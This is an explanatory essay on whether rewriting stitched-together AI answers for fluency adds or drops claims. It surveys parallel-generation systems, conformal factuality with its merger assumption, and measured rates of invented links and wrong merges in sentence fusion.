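# Does rewriting a stitched-together AI answer for fluency change what it says?

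## How answers come to be stitched together, and why they read badly

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally writes an answer from the first word to the last, and the text so far shapes what comes next. Some systems instead split a long answer into parts and have a model write each part, called a *fragment*, without access to the text of the others. The *concatenated answer* is the fragments joined end to end with no other change. It tends to read badly, so many systems add a last step, the *fluency rewrite*, in which a model is instructed to reword the text so that it reads smoothly but keeps its content.

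People who build and study these systems disagree about that last step. Some think the instruction is enough protection. Others argue that making separate statements flow adds claims about how they connect, which nobody has checked, and some would restrict the rewrite or drop it. Who is right depends largely on where the fragments come from and what is wrong with them when they appear side by side.

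### Why systems write the parts separately

The oldest reason for stitching answers together is speed. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so long answers are slow. If the model writes the parts of an answer simultaneously, they take only about as long as the slowest part. In *Skeleton-of-Thought*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that the chatbot Claude took 22 seconds to answer one question when it wrote straight through and 12 seconds when it wrote the parts in parallel. The extra work adds little time on a machine with few users, because most of the generating time goes into loading the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve several texts at once.

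Answers are also written in pieces because a model can take in only so much text at a time, and the source material for a long article may exceed that limit. In *ConvergeWriter*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that builds articles from Wikipedia pages, which they ran with a cap of 24,000 tokens. Even when the material fits, irrelevant text in a model's context dilutes the useful evidence and can lead to inconsistent reasoning and misplaced citations, according to *SearchArt* (2026), a technical report from Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team. Giving the model only the evidence for one chapter leaves less irrelevant text in its context.

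Answers are also stitched together so that every statement can be traced to a source. In *GINGER* (Łajewska and Balog, 2025), a model marks the smallest useful pieces of information in a set of retrieved passages. The system groups the pieces by the aspect of the question they answer, and a model summarises each group separately in one sentence of around 35 words. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for whole sections. Each section gets its own set of small facts, which no other section shares, and a separate component matches every finished sentence to the facts behind it. Keeping the material separate makes each fragment easy to check, because there are few sources to look at. A rewrite that mixes fragments together could lose that advantage.

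### Skeleton-of-Thought

*A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) credits Skeleton-of-Thought as the first work to put this approach into practice for modern language models. Ning and colleagues first ask the model for only the skeleton of an answer, a numbered list of three to ten points of three to five words each. They then send a second prompt for each point, all in parallel. Each prompt contains the question, the full skeleton and the number of one point, with an instruction to continue only that point, very briefly, in one or two sentences. A program then joins the results with no rewrite afterwards, so these answers are good examples of what concatenation does by itself.

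The method more than doubled the speed of eight of the twelve models the team tried, with a maximum speedup of 2.39 times. To judge quality, the team had GPT-4 compare each answer with one that the same model had written straight through. They ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for whichever answer came first. Overall, the parallel answer was at least as good in around 60% of cases. It scored higher on diversity and relevance but lower on coherence, which GPT-4's instructions defined as flowing logically from one point to the next without major gaps or inconsistencies. Even on coherence, the parallel answer was no worse about 60% of the time.

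Ning and colleagues found that the weak passages, emails and scripts usually lacked an introduction, a conclusion and sentences connecting consecutive points. For example, a script for a YouTube video on the history of jazz consists of eleven numbered points, with no greeting or farewell. The points were written separately, and seven of the first eight contain some form of "emerge", a natural verb for the birth of a musical style.

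These measurements are limited because a model judged the answers. The team ran no human evaluation, because people could easily have recognised the format. The format also explains part of the poor results. The joined answer kept the numbers and skeleton headings, which look odd in a letter, and the team thought deleting them would greatly improve such answers.

### Report writers that join and then polish

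Later systems apply the same idea to whole sections and then try to repair the result. Ji and colleagues' system retrieves documents on a topic and clusters them by similarity of content. A model summarises each cluster and drafts an outline in which each main chapter corresponds to exactly one cluster. It then writes each chapter independently, from that cluster's documents. After the system joins the chapters, a model receives the whole body for the first time and writes an introduction and a conclusion, which fixes one fault in the jazz script. The system finally prompts a model to polish the full text, improving its quality "without altering its core meaning or adding new facts", improving flow and transitions, removing redundant sentences or ideas, and ensuring a logical structure throughout. Ji and colleagues scored finished articles, and their ablation (a test with one component removed)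 took out the clustering, so their figures do not isolate the effect of the polish.

The research system in *SearchArt* works similarly. A planning phase gathers evidence and builds an outline with citation tags. The system then clears the context, and models write all chapters in parallel. Afterwards an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) revises all the drafts together for logical cohesion, uniform style and polish. Ordinary code generates the reference list, so matching citation numbers to evidence doesn't depend on the model.

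| System | What the model writing one fragment receives | What happens after the joining |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton-of-Thought, by Ning and colleagues | The question, the whole list of points, the number of its own point | Nothing |
| GINGER, by Łajewska and Balog | The question and one group of extracted facts | A rephrasing, with an instruction not to modify or add information |
| ConvergeWriter, by Ji and colleagues | The topic, the outline of its own chapter, documents from one cluster | An introduction and conclusion, then a polish of the whole |
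| The research system in *SearchArt* | The user's request, the outline of its own chapter, the evidence for it | Integration, a uniform style, a polish of the whole |

Systems vary in how much information they share between sections. *CogGen* (2026), another parallel report writer, supplies every section's writer with the outline of the whole report. None of these systems supplies the neighbouring text. *SurveyWeave* (2026) writes in sequence instead, and gives each section's writer all the finished earlier sections. The software company LangChain tried writing sections in parallel and gave it up. Its team recalls in *Open Deep Research* (2025) that the method was fast but produced disjoint reports because the section-writing agents were poorly coordinated.

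### What the writer of a fragment lacks

An invented case shows the trouble in miniature. Suppose someone asks how a certain town has changed in recent years, and a system produces four fragments, each from its own source:

1. The bridge opened in March 2019.
2. The town's population rose by about 4% between 2018 and 2022.
3. One survey suggests that the bridge may have shortened commutes.
4. The town's ferry stopped running in 2020.

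Each sentence is sound English, but together they read like disconnected notes. Each fault arises because the model writing the fragment had no access to some piece of information.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the logical quality of AI-written research reports, draws on a linguistic principle called given-to-new: a passage is easy to follow when it starts from something the reader already has and moves on to something new. The writer of an isolated fragment has to guess what is given, without a record of what the answer has already introduced. The first fragment opens with "The bridge", as if the reader had met it before. A more cautious writer would have explained which bridge, but if the writers of all four fragments had been as cautious, the answer would have contained four introductions.

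Pronouns raise a related problem because they take their meaning from an earlier phrase, which here is out of sight. Repeating the full name is safer, which is why "the town's" and "the bridge" each appear twice. If the fourth fragment had read "It stopped running in 2020", readers would have taken "it" to mean the bridge, or perhaps the survey. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) classifies errors of this type in summaries made of sentences copied whole from a document. Each sentence is faithful on its own, but a pronoun can end up with no clear referent, or with a different one from the original.

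The writer also cannot see what the answer already contains. *SurveyLens* (2026) compares a literature survey by AutoSurvey, a system that drafts subsections separately, with a human-written survey on the same topic. The human introduction is 259 words long, while AutoSurvey's is 7,001 words across eight subsections that keep paraphrasing the same reasons why the topic matters. Isolation may not be the only cause. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) attributes much of the repetition in research reports to systems that rely on a few sources and reuse them from section to section. The two causes reinforce each other, because a writer who cannot see the other sections does not know when they have already used the same source.

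Systems differ in how much information about order they give each writer. A writer in Skeleton-of-Thought gets the full list of points, including the position of its own, while a writer in GINGER gets no such list. Neither system gives a writer the sentence that will come just before its own text. In the example, the subject goes from the bridge to the population and back to the bridge, and the dates run 2019, then 2018 to 2022, then 2020. Words that depend on position, such as "also", "earlier" or "however", may therefore not fit what comes before them. *Extractive is not Faithful* has a category for this failure, *incomplete discourse*, which covers sentences whose linking word has lost the context it needs.

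The most serious gap is in how each point connects to the next. Ning and colleagues give the example of a question about how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began. In the third step of the parallel answer, the model settles on 3.5 billion years. In the fourth, written without that result, it calculates with 4.54 billion, the age of the Earth. In the fifth, it concludes that no specific number is possible.

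Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this gap directly in *Improving LLM Reasoning via Dependency-Aware Query Decomposition and Logic-Parallel Content Expansion*. They sorted questions into three groups, according to whether the points of a good answer are independent, need to match one another in context, or rely strictly on earlier results. When Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, expanded the points independently, its answers were worse than when it wrote straight through in both groups with dependencies, and no worse where the points were independent. A third method, which passes relevant content between linked points, beat straight-through writing in all three groups. On the strictly dependent questions, it was still 3.29 times as fast as straight-through writing, compared with 3.48 times for independent expansion. The harm therefore seems to come from the missing information, and very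 little from writing the points in parallel.

Reports written in one pass can contradict themselves too. Zhao and colleagues examined reports that models had written from a single prompt, and one divided Chinese households into social strata whose shares add up to more than 100%. A fluency rewrite should not fix contradictions like this. A model told to keep the content has to leave both 3.5 billion and 4.54 billion in place, and correcting either figure would break its instruction, even if the correction were welcome.

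### What counts as keeping the content

The four fragments are simple enough to make that instruction precise. A *claim* is a single statement that can be supported or unsupported on its own. Each fragment contains one main claim. The third fragment's claim is only that a survey suggests a possible effect on commutes, so it could be true even if commutes had in fact become longer.

One text *entails* another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The bridge opened in March 2019" entails "The bridge opened in 2019", but not the reverse. Two fragments can also together entail something that neither entails alone. For example, the dates when the bridge opened and the ferry stopped running together entail that the bridge opened first.

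Let F stand for all the fragments combined and R for the rewrite. An *addition* is a claim in R that F does not entail, and an *omission* is a claim in F that R does not entail. Suppose the fragments date a bridge's opening to March 2019 but don't mention what the bridge is made of. Rewriting this as "The steel bridge opened in 2019" adds the material and omits the month. If a rewrite has no additions or omissions, F and R entail each other.

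A *false relation* is an addition that links two supported claims by a relation, such as cause, place or time, that isn't in any fragment. In "The ferry stopped running because the bridge had opened," the word "because" adds a cause. An added relation of place is easier to miss. On a strict reading, even "the town's bridge" is an addition, because nothing in the four fragments places the bridge in the town, though the phrase sounds natural in an answer about the town.

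A *certainty shift* is a change in how confidently a text states a claim while the subject matter stays the same. An example is writing "The bridge shortened commutes" when the source says only that a survey suggested it did. By the entailment test this is also an addition, because the survey's suggestion doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Weakening a claim, such as changing "the population rose" to "the population may have risen", produces an omission. The separate name is useful because comparing topics, names and dates would not reveal these changes.

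### Which repairs need new content

Rearranging the sentences fixes some of the faults. The following version keeps both conditions: "The bridge opened in March 2019, and one survey suggests that it may have shortened commutes. The town's population rose by about 4% between 2018 and 2022, and its ferry stopped running in 2020." This version puts the two statements about the bridge together and replaces two repeated names with pronouns. It keeps the cautious wording about the survey and the word "about".

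Removing repetition is nearly as safe if the repeated passages entail each other. If the rise is "about 4%" in one fragment and "4.2%" in another, a model that cuts the second as redundant loses the more precise figure. Ji and colleagues' polishing prompt asks the model to remove redundant *ideas* as well as sentences, and leaves it to decide which ideas are redundant.

The tidied version is still disjointed, and a reader may well wonder what the ferry has to do with the population. Explaining that requires a link, which adds a new claim unless the fragments already entail it. The dates support "After the bridge opened, the ferry stopped running", though some readers will infer that the bridge caused the ferry to stop. No fragment supports "as a result" or "despite this".

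A transition phrase can also make text sound connected without stating how its parts relate. Zhao and colleagues describe a report on whether to resign from a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. It sets out the risks, then turns to the benefits with the phrase "from a career development perspective", but never explains how to weigh the risks against the benefits. The phrase makes that gap harder to notice.

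ConvergeWriter's polishing prompt asks for better transitions and bans new facts, and these two instructions can conflict. The system groups similar documents into clusters and bases each chapter on a different cluster, but nothing ensures that any of those documents explains how one chapter's subject relates to the next. When none does, the model can leave the transition abrupt, add an empty linking phrase, or supply the connection itself.

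## The case that an instructed rewrite is safe enough

One reply to that worry is that the model has little need to add facts during the rewrite, because every fact in the answer is already in its input. The first fragment gives the date the bridge opened, so the model doesn't have to recall it and only has to choose the wording and order. If language models mostly go wrong when they recall facts, a task without recall should produce far fewer errors.

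*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark built from long conversations, makes a similar distinction between two types of hallucination, the tendency of models to produce unfounded statements. In-parameter hallucinations conflict with what the model learned in training, while in-context hallucinations have no basis in the text supplied. The paper closely links the in-context type to instruction following, because the model has to restrict itself to the given text when told to. A fluency rewrite depends on the same ability.

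Supplying the facts also makes a large difference in practice. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of little-known people. With the person's Wikipedia page in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score measured whether a response contained enough correct information to answer the question, so an extra false sentence would not necessarily lower it. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests reading more directly, with questions about a 50,000-character record of a computer terminal. When the record contained a value, the strongest models almost always reported it correctly.

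The models did much worse when the information was missing. When the right response was "cannot determine", GPT-5.5 and o3 gave it only 76.9% of the time. A rewrite can pose a similar problem. The four fragments about the town don't explain why the ferry stopped, so the rewrite should leave the reason out. But models may be less likely to invent a reason in a rewrite than an answer to a question, because the rewrite doesn't require them to give a reason.

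### Conformal factuality, step by step

A method for guaranteeing factual answers makes it possible to state exactly what a safe rewrite requires. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, wanted answers to be correct with a probability that the user chooses. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses already-checked examples to decide how cautious to be with new ones. Their system takes an answer apart and puts it back together:

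1. A model splits the answer into claims.
2. The system scores each claim for how likely it is to be true. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim scores higher the more of them support it.
3. The system drops every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. A *merger*, here GPT-4 with a prompt, turns the remaining claims into continuous prose.

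The last step is a fluency rewrite in all but name, with the surviving claims in place of fragments.

The threshold comes from a set of calibration questions, for which people have compared the claims with a reference such as Wikipedia. For each question, the system finds the lowest threshold that is safe, which means the reference entails the output at that threshold and at every higher one. Suppose an answer about the bridge contains four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scored 2 is false. The lowest safe whole number is 3, which removes the false claim and also the true claim that scored 1.

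The system then sorts the lowest safe thresholds of all the calibration questions and picks one high enough to cover most of them. With *n* questions and a permitted error rate of α, it takes the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 99 questions and a permitted error rate of 10%, that is the 90th. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen number. In general:

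P(the reference entails the output) ≥ 1 − α

This is an average over questions, so the rate for one topic or one group of users can be lower.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4 did worst on the biographies, where fewer than a third of its original answers were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80%, and the answers kept around half of their claims. The researchers finished labelling before they ran the experiments, so these rates describe the claims that survived the filter, not the prose made by merging them.

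### What the merger has to get right

To connect the claims with the prose, Mohri and Hashimoto make what they call a natural assumption, that the merger neither adds nor removes claims. Their Assumption 5.1 expresses this through entailment. For any reference and any set of claims:

The reference entails the merged text **if and only if** it entails every one of the claims.

An added detail breaks the assumption in one direction, because the reference can entail every claim without entailing the merged text. Suppose the reference entails that the bridge opened in 2019 and that the ferry stopped in 2020. If the merger changes "the bridge" to "the steel bridge" and the reference doesn't mention steel, the reference doesn't entail the merged text.

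An omission can cause the opposite error. Suppose the original claims give the right date for the bridge and the wrong date for the ferry, and the merger leaves out the ferry. The reference then entails the merged text, even though it does not entail every original claim.

Because the assumption has to hold for any reference, it amounts to the standard already set for the fragments F and the rewrite R, that each must entail the other. If the reference is the list of claims itself, it entails every claim, so under the assumption it must also entail the merged text, which rules out additions. If the reference is the merged text, it entails itself, so it must also entail every claim, which rules out omissions. Even a true addition breaks the assumption, because some reference would not support it.

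Mohri and Hashimoto's sample outputs show that it can be hard to tell rewording from adding content. One maths answer has to add three powers of the imaginary unit *i*. The filter removes a wrong value for one of them, and the merged text then substitutes the two correct values into the sum. The resulting equation does not appear in the original answer, but it follows from the two surviving steps, so it is not an addition.

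The merged version of their biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian para-athlete, does add a claim. The original answer lists several medals without ranking them. The merged version mentions only his Paralympic bronze by name and introduces it with "Most notably", but nothing in the original entails that this medal matters most. Few readers would mind, and many would not count it as a factual error, but GPT-4 wrote it under a prompt that allowed only the facts provided.

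### What depends on the assumption

Theorem 4.1, the paper's general guarantee, does not need Assumption 5.1. It covers the system's final text, including merged prose, provided that calibration used the same kind of text. If the merger adds unsupported claims to calibration answers, the people checking them mark those answers as unsafe, and the system raises its threshold. A bad merger therefore makes the answers shorter, or even empty, but the promised rate still holds.

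Calibrating this way takes a lot of work. An answer with 20 claims, all with different scores, can lose them one at a time, leaving 20 possible sets of surviving claims. Someone would have to merge each set and check the resulting texts, which would contain 210 claims in total even if the merger added none. The definition of a safe threshold is also strict, because every higher threshold must be safe too. If the merger makes an error on a set of three claims, the system cannot count any looser threshold as safe, however accurate the longer texts are.

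Under Assumption 5.1, merging never changes what the reference has to entail, so people need to check each of the 20 claims only once, and the guarantee for the claims also covers the prose. Only additions can break that guarantee. If the merger leaves claims out, the prose has at least as much support as the claims did. Dropping a hedge, however, counts as an addition because it makes the claim stronger.

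Suppose a system permits an error rate of 10% and calibrates on claims alone, so that every retained claim has support in at least 90% of answers. Suppose also that the merger adds an unsupported claim in 5% of answers. The guaranteed rate then falls from 90% to 85%, because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where every addition falls on an answer that was otherwise sound. If the two faults were independent, the share of fully supported answers would be 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), and if the additions fell only on answers that already contained an error, it would stay at 90%.

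An operator who knew the merger's error rate could make up the difference by allowing only 5% errors among the claims. The drawbacks can be severe, as Rehman and Yeh (2026) found in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which applied the method to answers built from several rounds of document search. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result across the six combinations of model and dataset.

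| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in which every retained claim has support | 55.6–76.0% | 88.7–91.3% | 95.8–97.2% |
| Claims retained | 100% | 19.7–60.3% | 4.4–31.1% |
| Answers with any claims left | 100% | 32.0–78.0% | 9.7–51.4% |

An empty answer counts as fully supported, which inflates the figures in the top row. When GPT-4o-mini answered real search queries at the 95% target, 96.4% of its answers passed, but fewer than one in ten contained anything, and only 71.7% of those had full support. Rehman and Yeh's system returns the surviving claims without merging them. If it did merge them, the merging step could add material only to answers that still had content. If half the answers were empty, an addition rate of 5% across all answers would mean a rate of 10% among the non-empty ones.

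Mohri and Hashimoto suggest the simpler remedy of showing the claims beside the prose so that users can check the merged text against them. They propose it for a variant of their method that guarantees only that a certain fraction of the listed claims is correct, and this guarantee doesn't cover the merged text. The idea also works for the full method. A reader who wants the guarantee can rely on the list and treat the prose as a convenience. Checking the prose is harder, because the reader has to notice any claim in it that isn't in the list.

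### How often merging adds something

Whether an instructed rewrite is safe enough depends on how often the model adds or drops information. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) is one of the few papers to measure this directly, which it did as a check on a larger project. The researchers wanted factual texts for training models, so they had Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B write biographies. They then split the biographies into claims and removed every claim that the person's Wikipedia page did not support. They told a third model, Llama 3 8B, to merge the remaining claims into a paragraph without adding or removing any information. They chose Llama 3 after comparing outputs by hand, because the other two models tended to leave claims out.

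If every step had worked perfectly, Wikipedia would have supported all the claims in the rebuilt texts. It supported 94.4% of them in the biographies that began with Mistral and 92.7% in those that began with Llama-2. The researchers examined 20 of the faulty texts and traced the fault to merging in 5. They concluded that merging introduces some hallucinations but that these are "relatively rare".

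When the same two models wrote biographies from memory, with no filter, Wikipedia supported only 29.6% of Mistral's claims and 31.6% of Llama-2's. Most of the gap between these figures and the results after rewriting comes from the filter, which had removed the unsupported claims before Llama 3 began to write. It is fairer to compare those results with 100%, and the whole process fell short of that by 5.6 and 7.3 percentage points.

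If merging accounts for a quarter of the shortfall, in line with the 5 texts out of 20, its error rate is roughly 1.4% to 1.8% of claims. Even a rate this low adds up over a long answer. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-claim answer would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰, or about 25%, at the lower rate and about 30% at the higher one. To stay within the worked example's 5% for answers of that length, a merger could add only about one unsupported claim in every 390.

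This estimate is rough for several reasons:

- **The sample is tiny.** Five out of 20 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 9% to 49%. That alone stretches the estimate for a 20-claim answer from about 9% to about 50%.
- **The 20 were whole texts.** A text with a merging fault may contain other faults too, so a quarter of the faulty texts need not mean a quarter of the unsupported claims.
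- **Errors may cluster.** If a few difficult biographies account for most of them, fewer answers are affected.
- **The checker makes mistakes.** The software that compared claims with Wikipedia agreed with human labels 83% of the time. It sometimes rejected true claims, especially vague ones. The same software did the filtering and the final scoring, so a false claim that slipped past it the first time would probably do so again. The scores therefore reflect how far splitting and merging changed the text more than how true the text was.

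Llama 3 8B was also a small model, and a stronger one might well do better. Given this measurement, the optimistic view is still reasonable if we count how many claims go wrong, but less so if we count how many long answers contain at least one error, which is what a guarantee for whole answers has to cover.

In their March 2026 study, Chen and colleagues used a newer merger, gpt-5-nano, with prompts almost identical to Mohri and Hashimoto's. But they measured factuality on the list of retained claims, before merging. They used the merged text to judge whether an answer was still useful, mainly by asking whether it contained enough correct information to answer the question. That score can fall if the merger omits a claim, but will often stay the same if it adds one. The merger could therefore have broken Assumption 5.1 regularly without affecting the factuality results.

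They did find that the guarantee for the claims is fragile. At high factuality targets, many answers came out empty or too thin to be useful. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from other models, factuality could fall below the guaranteed level, most sharply on maths problems. It also fell when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration set as well restored the guaranteed level but left more answers empty.

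Even a calibration on merged text holds only under the conditions in which it was done, so an operator who switches to a different merger would need to calibrate again. The false claims in the experiment also went through the filter, where a better scoring method might have caught them, whereas anything a merger adds is never scored because it comes after filtering.

### Claims that rely on other claims

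The method also assumes that an answer is correct whenever each of its claims is correct. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, accept this assumption for tasks such as writing a biography but reject it for reasoning. In one of their examples, a model works out the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. The filter removes the second expression but keeps the step that begins "Setting these equal". The remaining steps are all true, but a reader can no longer see what "these" refers to or why the step follows.

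Their own method keeps a step only if the steps it relies on also survive. On competition maths problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and they kept close to 80% of their claims. When the team tried to map the same kind of dependence in biographies, the results made no sense, because facts about a life have no fixed logical order. That suggests an instructed rewrite should be safest for answers made of separate facts, which the model can put in almost any order without having to explain how one leads to another.

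Even biographies can have this problem. The original answer about Sharad Kumar says that he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. In the merged version, he still pursues sport "despite his condition", but the polio is no longer mentioned, so readers never learn what the condition was. GPT-4 left that gap open. A merger that filled such a gap, by naming a likely condition or writing out the missing step of a calculation, would produce a smoother text, but what it wrote would be an addition unless the surviving claims entailed it.

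## Why smoothing text can create new claims

Critics of the instructed rewrite agree with its supporters that the model already has every fact it needs, but argue that fluent prose also needs relations between the facts. Connected writing constantly indicates that one event came after another, caused it, happened in the same place or involved the same person. Separate fragments contain few such relations. Critics conclude that a model that has to make the fragments flow must either leave a missing relation out or supply it itself.

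Adding a link between fragments creates a false relation unless the fragments entail that link. In research on summaries, *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) classifies this fault as a *discourse link error*, in which a summary links several sentences incorrectly. This category is separate from the one for information absent from the source, because every name, date and event in a false relation can come from the source.

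### A smooth sentence, claim by claim

Suppose a model turns the four fragments about the town into one sentence:

"After opening in March 2019, the bridge shortened commutes, attracted residents and ended the ferry."

This reads much better than the fragments, and everything in it has some basis in them. But only the opening phrase survives intact.

| Part of the rewrite | What the fragments contain | Change |
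|---|---|---|
| After opening in March 2019 | The bridge opened in March 2019 | None |
| the bridge shortened commutes | One survey suggests that it may have | A lost hedge |
| attracted residents | The population rose by about 4% between 2018 and 2022 | An invented cause and a lost figure |
| ended the ferry | The ferry stopped running in 2020 | An invented cause and a lost date |

The population could have risen because of births or new housing, and some of the rise may have come before the bridge opened. The rewrite could be true even if the population didn't rise, since more people may have left than arrived. The ferry could have stopped for many reasons.

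The sentence is smooth because it has one subject and three short verbs in a row, and undoing any of the changes spoils that. Restoring the hedge gives "the bridge may, according to one survey, have shortened commutes, attracted residents and ended the ferry". This is clumsier, and it creates a new false connection by suggesting that the survey also covered the residents and the ferry.

Restoring the figure causes a different problem. Writing that the bridge "attracted about 4% more residents between 2018 and 2022" implies that it attracted them before it opened. Dropping the figure also removes the dates that would have alerted a reader to the mistake.

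"The bridge shortened commutes, raised the population and ended the ferry" reads smoothly because the bridge is the subject of all three verbs, but this wording invents causes for the last two changes. Without those causes, the sentence needs three subjects and reads like a disconnected list, "the bridge shortened commutes, the population rose and the ferry stopped running". In cases like this, the less accurate wording is the smoother one. Having all the facts in the model's input doesn't prevent the error, because the model doesn't have to recall anything to write "ended the ferry".

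### A smooth version that adds nothing

If smoothness always required new claims, no fluent version of the fragments could be faithful. But this one is:

"The town's population rose by about 4% between 2018 and 2022. A bridge opened in March 2019, and the town's ferry stopped running in 2020. One survey suggests that the bridge may have shortened commutes."

Every part of this version follows from the fragments, and it leaves nothing out. It flows because the first sentence sets up a period and the second describes what else happened in it. No single fragment contains the relation "during those years", but it follows from the dates taken together. So instead of leaving a gap or inventing a link, a rewriter can find a relation that the fragments already entail.

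That option isn't always available. Without the dates, nothing in the fragments would connect the ferry to the population, and the best honest link would be something like "also". So the view is too strong if it means that every smooth rewrite adds claims. It is more plausible that smoothing risks adding claims when the fragments entail no useful relation, because the smoothest wording then often adds one.

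The faithful version adds nothing, but some readers will still suspect that the bridge put the ferry out of business. It is hard to put events side by side without suggesting a cause. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) describes an attempt to produce short texts about causally independent events in a very plain format. Each text has four past-tense sentences that begin with the same noun phrase, with no pronouns or connectives linking them. In pilot runs, open-weight models wrote the texts, and the models judging them often reported causal links between independent events. Either the texts hinted at causes or the judges inferred causes that the texts didn't suggest.

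There is some evidence that models too readily infer that one statement explains another. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models can tell when one does. The more vocabulary or concepts two statements shared, the more likely models were to infer an explanation, whether or not there was one. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations but also more likely to infer false ones. The fragments of a stitched-together answer share a topic, so models might wrongly connect them too. However, the experiment tested how models judge statements, and they might not make the same mistake when writing.

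The target answers used to judge a model can also favour added links. *KSOD* (2025) gives an example from a dataset for *sentence fusion*, the task of combining two or more sentences into one. A model left two statements as separate sentences: a man eventually paid his creditors in full, and some inheritance was left for his descendants. The dataset's target joins them with "so that", and the model's version counts as an error. Whoever wrote the target may have known that the two were connected, but a model given only the statements has to guess.

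### Early experiments on joining sentences

Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, examined summary sentences in which five news summarisation systems had fused two sentences from an article. About four crowd workers judged whether each fused sentence was faithful to the article. On average, 61.7% of the systems' fused sentences were faithful, while 78.4% were grammatical.

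Plain joining was the safest way to combine two sentences. When a system put a stretch of one sentence next to a stretch of similar length from the other, the result was faithful 82.6% of the time. That rate fell to 69.4% when one stretch was longer than the other, to 53.1% when the system replaced a pronoun or description in one sentence with a different description from the other, and to 25.2% for all remaining methods. The most faithful of the five systems also relied most on plain joining.

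There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The workers often disagreed and rated only 88.4% of the fused sentences in human-written summaries as faithful, so even good sentences would not have scored 100%. The systems also chose their own methods and may have used the complex ones on pairs that were harder to combine. Finally, summarising requires leaving things out, which a fluency rewrite must not do.

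*Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) sets a task much closer to the rewrite. Models must combine two overlapping sentences into their *union*, a single sentence that contains all of their information, adds none and repeats none. This is the standard already set for F and R, plus a ban on repetition. The researchers tested three models, including GPT-3, and the best, PRIMERA, got both content and repetition fully right only 29.7% of the time.

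To find out why, the researchers examined what all three models had written for 20 examples with errors. They attributed 13 of the 19 faithfulness errors to *wrong attachment*, in which a model connects a detail to the wrong person or event. Only 3 came from information outside the two source sentences. In one example, a source sentence about an air crash said that someone in the cockpit had turned off both engines, "something experienced pilots would not do". A model used only material from the sources, but it applied the quoted remark to the fact that the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, were out of unison.

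People did far better at the same task. When the researchers checked 100 unions written by trained annotators, they found unfaithful content in only one. But the annotators could skip pairs that didn't combine well, and they skipped 458, about 19% of the total. Of 30 skipped pairs sampled, 19 had no overlapping information to combine, so a union would have just placed one sentence after the other. A model told to smooth a whole answer normally can't skip sentences that don't combine well.

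### Kasner and Dušek's pipeline

The most detailed counts come from a system that works much like a stitched answer. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, started with database entries, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Their system turns a set of entries into a paragraph in four steps:

1. A fixed template turns each entry into a plain sentence, such as "Allen Forrest performs Pop music."
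2. An ordering model sorts the sentences.
3. A grouping model decides which neighbouring sentences to combine.
4. A compression model fuses each group, replaces repeated names with pronouns and smooths the wording.

The template sentences are like fragments, because each one comes from a single entry. The last step is a fluency rewrite, which the model learned from examples instead of following an instruction. Kasner and Dušek took 934,000 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and used other models to break them into simple sentences without pronouns. They trained BART-base, a small model that predates ChatGPT, to turn the simple sentences back into the original paragraphs. They also made a filtered version of the training data, keeping only the roughly three-quarters of examples in which an automatic entailment check found no difference in content.

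Kasner and Dušek also built two shorter versions. The two-stage system has no grouping model. The one-stage system has no ordering model either, so its rewriter gets the sentences in random order. They inspected 100 outputs from each system on two datasets: WebNLG, which covers many subjects, and E2E, which contains restaurant descriptions. The table shows the number of errors, and one output can contain several.

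| System | WebNLG: hallucinations | WebNLG: wrong merges | E2E: hallucinations | E2E: wrong merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, full data | 3 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Two stages, full data | 8 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| One stage, full data | 28 | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| Three stages, filtered data | 2 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Two stages, filtered data | 5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| One stage, filtered data | 8 | 40 | 11 | 2 |

On WebNLG, the filtered three-stage system almost never invented a fact from nothing, but it made 37 wrong merges, most of which combined unrelated facts that shared a subject or an object. Kasner and Dušek give the pattern of "X was born in Y" and "X worked as Z" becoming "X worked as Z in Y". A careful merge would drop only the repeated subject and keep both verbs, as in "X was born in Y and worked as Z". If the rewriter also drops "was born", "in Y" attaches to "worked", the only verb left. The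 new sentence is shorter and reads naturally, but it omits where X was born and claims that X worked in Y.

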